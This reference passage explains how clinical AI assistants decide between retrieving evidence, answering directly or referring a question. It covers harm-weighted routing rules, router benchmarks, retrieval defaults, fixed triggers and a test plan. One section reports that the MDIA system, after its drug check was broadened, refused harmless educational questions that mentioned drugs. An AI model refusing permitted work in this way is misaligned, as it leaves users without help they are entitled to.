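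Such a review is harder when the answer has no sources. In the tramadol case, if the assistant says only "He doesn't need a lower dose," the doctor has no reasoning to examine. If it adds "The dose should be lower only if clearance is below 30 mL/min, and his is 52," the doctor can check the rule and the patient's clearance, but has to find the source of the rule unless the answer links to the recommendation.

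The criterion is that the clinician can review the basis for an answer, whether or not the system searched. A selective router could therefore be acceptable, but the developer needs to give clinicians another way to check the direct answers. Otherwise the FDA might treat that part of the product as a medical device. Adding a citation after the model has written a direct answer only partly solves this, because the citation shows that a source agrees with the answer but not what the model based the answer on.

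Citations alone may not be enough either, because a well-cited answer can still omit a contraindication, as in the sumatriptan example. To follow the FDA's recommendation to show patient-specific information and unknowns, the tool would have to check the patient's record, or at least state that it had not.

A well-sourced answer can also fail the test if the clinician has no time to read the sources. In its 2026 guidance, the FDA says that software intended for time-critical decisions might not allow independent review, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency did not define "time-critical", so the status of a tool that emergency doctors use for urgent treatment decisions is uncertain. Covington also notes that the guidance does not specifically address AI, so developers have to work out what counts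 as the basis of a language model's answer.

Clinicians may misjudge a recommendation even when they can review it. Kucharski describes a study of an AI decision-support tool in Kenyan primary care, covering almost 1,500 patient visits. The tool's recommendations agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but clinicians ignored just over 60% of its suggestions for changing their notes. When they acted on its advice, they were more likely to adopt harmful recommendations than beneficial ones.

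## How should a routing policy be chosen and tested?

A clinical routing policy should weight errors by their consequences, because simply maximizing the number of correct answers treats all errors alike. A missed drug interaction can kill a patient, while a loose definition of a medical term may do no harm.

### A rule that weighs harm

For a single question, let r be the chance that retrieval rescues a wrong direct answer and s the chance that it spoils a right one. Let A be the harm that the rescued error would have done, B the harm from an error that retrieval introduces, and C the cost of the delay, all in the same units. Then

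expected harm of answering directly = r × A + harm when both answers are wrong

expected harm of retrieving = s × B + harm when both answers are wrong + C

If the two wrong answers do equal harm, the shared term cancels, and the system should retrieve when

r × A > s × B + C.

Suppose one clinician asks whether a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, can take a certain antibiotic, and another asks what "nephrotic" means. Suppose also that both questions have the same chance of rescue and the same chance of spoiling.

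| | Drug interaction | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rescue (r) | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of spoiling (s) | 5% | 5% |
| Harm avoided (A) | 100 | 2 |
| Harm caused (B) | 20 | 2 |
| Cost of delay (C) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| r × A | 10 | 0.2 |
| s × B + C | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Decision | Retrieve | Answer directly |

A wrong direct answer about warfarin misses the interaction, and the patient may bleed. The typical retrieval error is assumed to be a false warning, which leads the doctor to prescribe a second-choice antibiotic. For the definition, neither error matters much, so the choice depends on the delay.

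High stakes don't always favour retrieval. Suppose retrieval's errors about warfarin were also missed interactions, so B is 100, and retrieval corrected 5% of answers but introduced errors into 10%. The two sides would then be 5 and 10.5, and the system should answer directly. Choosing the safer option matters more when the consequences are serious, but testing is needed to show which option is safer.

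Doctors have long used similar reasoning about diagnostic tests. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes Pauker and Kassirer's testing threshold, the probability of disease at which a clinician has no preference between ruling the disease out and ordering an imperfect test. A search resembles such a test because it can mislead as well as inform. *The threshold model revisited* gives the underlying comparison for treatment, which weights the outcomes with and without treatment by the probability of disease.

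Nobody knows r and s for a single question in advance, but a developer can estimate them for a type of question. *SearchHorizonBench* (2026) suggests focusing on estimating the benefit of a search rather than its cost. On general questions, a rule using per-question estimates of benefit beat the best fixed policy by 2.48 points, on a scale that subtracts the cost of searching from answer quality. A rule using per-question estimates of cost gained only 0.68 points, which could be chance, and using both gained 2.49. The estimates came from trial runs with graded answers, which a live router would not have.

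### A fair comparison for a router

Developers often compare a router with a system that retrieves five or more passages for every question. But a system can also save work without a confidence signal, either by retrieving just one passage for every question or by running a search for only a random half of the questions. In a June 2026 paper, since revised, Dong and colleagues compared routers with the best of these simple policies. They used short general-knowledge questions, so their method applies to medicine more readily than their figures do.

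Each policy had a cap on the average number of passages per question. The router read zero, one or five passages, depending on the average log probability of the model's direct answer. Under the same cap, the simple policy used the best fixed number of passages or the best random mixture of two numbers. The researchers chose every policy on some of the questions and scored it on the rest.

For a router that chooses between two actions, such as searching and not searching, they show that

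advantage over random searching = share searched × (average gain on the questions searched − average gain on all questions),

where the gain is +1 for a rescue, −1 for a harm and 0 otherwise.

Their results for Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA, with passages from Wikipedia, show how much a real router can miss. The model got 682 of every 1,000 questions right when it answered directly and 616 when it was given five passages, so the best simple policy was never to retrieve. The real router got 692 right, about 10 more than that policy, but a perfect router would have got 774.

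With a cap of two passages, that router searched for about 140 of the 1,000 questions. Accuracy on those questions rose by about 7 percentage points, whereas retrieving five passages for every question lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. Routing by confidence therefore identified questions where a search helped, but it achieved only about a ninth of the possible gain.

The table shows, in percentage points, the router's lead over the best simple policy in each of the seven set-ups. "Pool" means a small set of passages that usually contained the answer. In the last column, the simple policy could use as much time as the router, including the time the router spent on its draft answers.

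| Questions, model and source | Cap of half a passage | Cap of two passages | Cap of two, equal time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 8B, pool | +7.5 | +1.1 | −3.0 |
| Natural Questions, 8B, pool | +5.4 | +0.2 | −3.3 |
| MS MARCO, 8B, pool | +2.1 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| TriviaQA, 8B, Wikipedia | +3.7 | +5.1 | +4.4 |
| Natural Questions, 8B, Wikipedia | +2.9 | +0.6 | −2.7 |
| TriviaQA, 32B, Wikipedia | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
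| Natural Questions, 32B, Wikipedia | +1.2 | +3.5 | +3.2 |

When retrieval is capped at an average of half a passage per question, every policy has to leave many questions without evidence. The router performed best in all seven set-ups because it gave passages to the questions on which the model was least confident. Low confidence distinguished questions where adding a first passage rescued the answer from those where it harmed the answer, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.74.

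With a looser cap, rationing searches matters less, and the router gains mainly by skipping searches that would make answers worse. In the pools, retrieval harmed at most 3.7% of answers, so the router had little to gain this way. Wikipedia passages often led models to replace right answers with wrong ones, so skipping those searches helped. On TriviaQA, the 8B model's router gained 5.1 points by skipping the search for 61% of questions.

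Confidence was almost useless for choosing how many passages to read. Its AUROC for the step from one passage to five was 0.44 to 0.58, and three-level routers did no better than two-level ones. When the simple policy could read two or three passages for every question, it beat the router by 1.3 points on the TriviaQA pools with a cap of two. In two of the pools, the search engine's similarity scores predicted the benefit of further passages better than confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.69.

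The draft answer is the main hidden cost. A router that drafts every answer saves time compared with constant retrieval only if

share of questions it doesn't search > time for a draft ÷ time to retrieve and answer.

For the 8B model on TriviaQA with Wikipedia, a draft took 107 milliseconds and an answer with one passage took 132, so the router had to skip 81% of searches to save any time. An answer with five passages took 201 milliseconds, which lowered the threshold to 53%. Clinical answers are much longer than trivia answers, and most of the time goes on writing, so search would take a smaller share of the total and a router would probably have to skip even more searches.

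Some of the gains also depend on how answers are scored. The 32B router's 3.5-point lead on Natural Questions fell to 0.6 points when an answer had to match the reference exactly rather than just contain it.

### Comparing policies on the same answers

If a team runs two policies separately, the model may write different answers or the search may return different passages, and the team can mistake these differences for an effect of the policy. This could easily have happened with Sah and colleagues' router.

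*Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (Chhikara, August 2026) removes this error by collecting every answer in advance. The study fixed three batches of passages for each question. The model answered and stated its confidence before receiving any passages and again after each batch. Software then replayed these stored answers under different policies, and each policy had access only to the answers up to the point where it stopped. Because the passages and stored answers were the same for every policy, only the policy could change the result.

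The study used this method to test calibration on multi-step general questions. The policy answered if confidence was at least 0.7 and otherwise retrieved the next batch. If confidence was still below 0.7 after three batches, the policy referred the question to someone else when confidence was above 0.3 and abstained otherwise. One version used the model's stated confidence, and the other used calibrated confidence, rescaled using separate questions so that 0.7 should mean about a 70% chance of being right. The table gives results per 1,000 questions for Mistral Small 4 on MuSiQue, the harder dataset.

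| Policy | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Batches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 159 | 838 | 3 | 0.26 |
| Calibrated confidence | 33 | 40 | 927 | 2.92 |
| Always read three batches, then answer | 549 | 451 | 0 | 3 |

Calibration raised accuracy among the questions answered from 15.9% to 45.5%, but the system answered only 73 questions. It gave 126 fewer right answers and about 800 fewer wrong ones. Whether that is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and on what happens to the 927 unanswered questions. Overall accuracy treats an unanswered question the same as a dangerous error, so tests of clinical models should report right answers, wrong answers and unanswered questions separately.

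On average across the three models tested, each new batch of evidence corrected 17.7% of answers and made 3.6% wrong. Chhikara concludes that calibrated confidence can show how risky it is to answer now, but not whether the next search will help. The calibration had been fitted to answers written without evidence, so after three batches it made all three models' confidence less accurate than the original ratings.

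Replay can't test a policy that changes the search queries, because the passages are fixed. Chhikara's batches also contained passages known to support the answer, which a real search may not find. But for a router that searches once or not at all, a developer needs only two stored answers per question and can then compare any number of policies without running the model again.

### Should a system search by default?

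She et al. advise developers to retrieve by default unless they have checked the model's confidence in the relevant medical field. They argue that an unnecessary search often does less harm than missing critical information. Kim et al. found that conventional retrieval lowered accuracy on exam questions for six of nine models, including the strongest, and advise developers to test whether retrieval helps instead of assuming it does.

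The disagreement partly reflects how much the models already knew. She and colleagues' strongest case for retrieval comes from a model whose direct answers to specialist questions were little better than guesses, whereas GPT-5.4 answered most of Kim and colleagues' published cases correctly on its own. On MedXpertQA, the specialist test both studies used, their results point in the same direction. Conventional retrieval raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 13.6% to 16.2% and Llama-3.1-70B's from 21.4% to 26.0%. On MedQA, the same pipeline lowered the larger model's score from 79.6% to 77.2%. Each test had 500 questions, so chance may explain some of these differences.

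The right default depends more on rescues and harms than on how reliable the model's confidence is. The harm rule also takes account of how serious the errors are. In She and colleagues' specialist test, retrieval rescued five times as many answers as it harmed, so answering directly would be safer only if the errors retrieval caused were more than five times as serious as those it prevented. For GPT-5.4 on the published cases, harms outnumbered rescues. If retrieval rescued 4% of answers and harmed 9%, say, it would be worthwhile only if the errors it prevented were more than twice as serious as those it caused.

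*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) offers some evidence for retrieval on realistic questions. The study used cases that primary care doctors had sent to specialists to test 20 language models and four clinical tools that retrieve evidence. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. The study can't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the products also differ in their instructions. Asking for more complete advice improved the general models but made the clinical tools worse, which suggests that the tools' makers had already tuned them for this kind of question.

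The conditions that favour each default are fairly clear:

| | Retrieve by default | Answer directly by default |
|---|---|---|
| The model's direct answers to such questions | Often wrong | Nearly always right |
| What the answer depends on | Recent guidance, a local protocol or the patient's record | Settled textbook knowledge |
| The corpus | Current and likely to contain the answer | Dated, or full of passages that are nearly relevant |
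| Irrelevant passages | A filter can reject them all | The model reads whatever the search returns |
| The more serious error | Relying on a missing or outdated fact | Losing a right answer, or answering too late |

The choice of corpus can reverse the result. Kim and colleagues' improved pipeline lowered the two Llama models' accuracy on the published cases when they limited it to Wikipedia, or to textbooks, review articles and guidelines. It raised accuracy when they added PubMed to these sources.

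A developer with no measurements yet could search by default and use a filter that can discard every passage, as in Kim and colleagues' improved pipeline. This is slower than answering directly, but it limits the damage from irrelevant passages. Another option, suggested by She and colleagues, is to use confidence-based routing in fields where developers have validated it and always retrieve elsewhere.

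### Fixed triggers

A fixed trigger forces a search whenever a question has a certain feature, as the mental-health gate described earlier does for any mention of suicide. The trigger doesn't depend on the model's confidence, and a hospital can read the rule and check when it was used. In medicine, doses, drug interactions, recently changed guidelines, and facts about the patient make sense as triggers.

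A search will often be unnecessary for dosing questions, but the harm rule can justify it. If a search corrects 5% of dosing answers and each error would do 100 units of harm, it prevents five units per question on average. That is far more than the harm from a delay worth half a unit, provided that retrieval rarely turns a correct dose into a wrong one. The trigger also has to detect questions that don't mention a dose, such as whether a patient can restart metformin.

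A rule that triggers a lookup for drug interactions helps only if the search finds the relevant evidence. *Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications* (2025) tested a system on pairs of drugs that patients should not take together. The system identified 29 pairs and cited evidence, but called 21 others safe after finding no evidence about them. *LABEL* found that retrieval failed far more often for contraindications than for approved uses. When the rule triggers a lookup, the system should therefore search drug labels or an interaction database, and report an empty result as "no evidence found", not as "safe".

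Updates to the corpus are a better trigger for looking up changed guidelines than the model's training cut-off. Whenever a new version of a guideline arrives, the developer adds its subject to a list, and the router searches for every question on that subject. The painkiller in the earlier example would be on the list, so the router would search even though nothing in the question showed that the maximum dose had changed. This works only if someone keeps the corpus up to date.

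Questions that depend on the patient should trigger a search of the patient's record. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* tested 28 models and found that scores on fixed cases consistently overstated how well the models responded when a patient's details changed. A model therefore needs to find the right laboratory result, but it may still fail to adjust its answer to that result.

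The search must also cover the doctors' notes. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) compared a language-model system with conventional rules for checking prescriptions. The rules found none of the true risks in special populations, such as frail older people or patients with kidney impairment, because hospitals rarely store these facts in the database fields the rules check.

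Triggers can be too broad. *MDIA* (2026), a medical system made up of several cooperating models, added a check of drugs against the patient's condition before any writing task. This should stop it from translating, for example, a leaflet that recommends loperamide, a diarrhoea drug, to someone with a fever. Extending the check to every type of task lowered the system's score by 13.8 points on a sample of 50, because it refused harmless educational questions that mentioned drugs. A trigger that only starts a search would do less damage than one that can refuse, but it could still slow down answers to many questions that don't need evidence.

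### When to abstain or refer

Sometimes neither retrieving evidence nor answering directly is safe enough. In the warfarin example, suppose that in 4% of cases the answer is wrong on both paths, with a harm of 100 units. The expected harm of retrieving is then 1 + 4 + 0.5 = 5.5 units. If the time and remaining risk involved in asking a pharmacist amount to 3 units, the system should refer the question.

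A poor search result can be a signal to refer. *MedFabric* (2026) tested this on software that detects fabricated details in medical text. Half of its cases came with the right passage and half with a wrong one. The software declined to judge cases where the question and passage shared few distinctive words, and its F1 on the cases it judged rose from 61.0 to 74.2. Since 99% of the judged cases had the right passage, it must have declined about half of all cases. The wrong passages were easy to spot, with an average similarity of 0.03 against 0.37 for the right ones. A passage about the right drug but the wrong patients would be much harder to detect this way.

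Whether to refer a question can also depend on its subject. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026) describes MIND, a psychiatry model that generally can't answer questions about drug interactions. Its developers consider it appropriate for a clinician to answer these, because the answer usually depends on the patient's circumstances. When the user is already a clinician, the tool needs to refer them to someone else, such as a pharmacist or a specialist.

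Abstaining is safe only if someone else then deals with the question. Wu and colleagues estimated that taking no action could have caused severe harm in 37% of their cases, a higher rate than from following any of the models they tested.

### Counting errors by severity

The invented example near the start of this reference had 60 rescues and 50 harms in 1,000 questions, so constant retrieval raised accuracy by one point. Suppose clinicians now grade each of those errors:

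| Severity of the error | Weight | Rescued | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1 | 40 | 20 |
| Moderate | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Severe | 100 | 5 | 10 |
| Number of answers | | 60 | 50 |
| Weighted harm | | 690 | 1,220 |

Retrieval prevents 690 units of harm but causes 1,220, so the more accurate policy does more harm overall. The weights are a value judgement, so a team should check whether its decision changes under other weights that clinicians find reasonable. The result also depends on only 15 severe errors, and a split of 5 to 10 could easily be chance.

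Harm can be graded with published scales. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) uses five levels from the World Health Organization: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. Wu and colleagues combine similar levels with a nine-point scale for whether a doctor should take an action. A score of 9 means leaving the action out could do severe harm, and a score of 1 means taking it could. Three physicians rate each action, and an action counts as severe only if all three agree. This method captures omissions, which made up more than 80% of the severe errors in their study.

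### A test plan

A hospital or developer could test a routing policy in seven steps.

1. Collect questions from the clinicians who will use the tool, and add extra ones about doses, interactions, local protocols and patients' records. Include the hardest questions available, as She and colleagues advise, since results on standard exams can make a router look more reliable than it is. Keep some questions private so that nobody can tune a system to them.

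2. Add questions about guidelines that changed recently. Zeng and colleagues gave models no guideline text, only the old recommendation, or the old recommendation with evidence from the new one. These conditions correspond to a direct answer, a search of an outdated corpus and a successful search, so they show what each outcome would do to the answer.

3. Write variants of some cases. In one set, change a detail that should alter the advice, such as moving a patient's kidney function across a cut-off. In another, change details that should make no difference. Every system in Wu and colleagues' study did worse on variants of the second kind.

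4. Run the same model with and without retrieval, with all other settings the same, and repeat each run several times. Store the answers, passages, confidence scores and response times.

5. Have clinicians grade the answers without knowing which path produced them. Count rescues and harms at each level of severity, and count unanswered questions separately.

6. Replay the candidate policies on the stored answers, and compare each router with never searching, always searching, and searching at random equally often. Set thresholds on one part of the questions and report results on the rest. In one of Dong and colleagues' set-ups, a threshold tuned on 120 questions looked 2.6 points better than it really was, compared with 0.5 points for one tuned on 960. They also tried choosing a policy from a pilot of 400 questions, which worked well when one policy was clearly best but poorly when several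 were close. A pilot of that size says little about rare disasters. If 400 questions produce no severe harm, the true rate could still be about 0.7%.

7. Once the tool is in use, log every routing decision with its reason, the source searched, the passages found, and the versions of the model and corpus. For a random sample of questions, run the other path in the background and grade both answers. Kim and colleagues advise repeating the comparison with and without retrieval whenever the model, retriever, corpus or intended use changes. A stronger model may need fewer searches, and an updated corpus may make a search worthwhile where it used to do harm.
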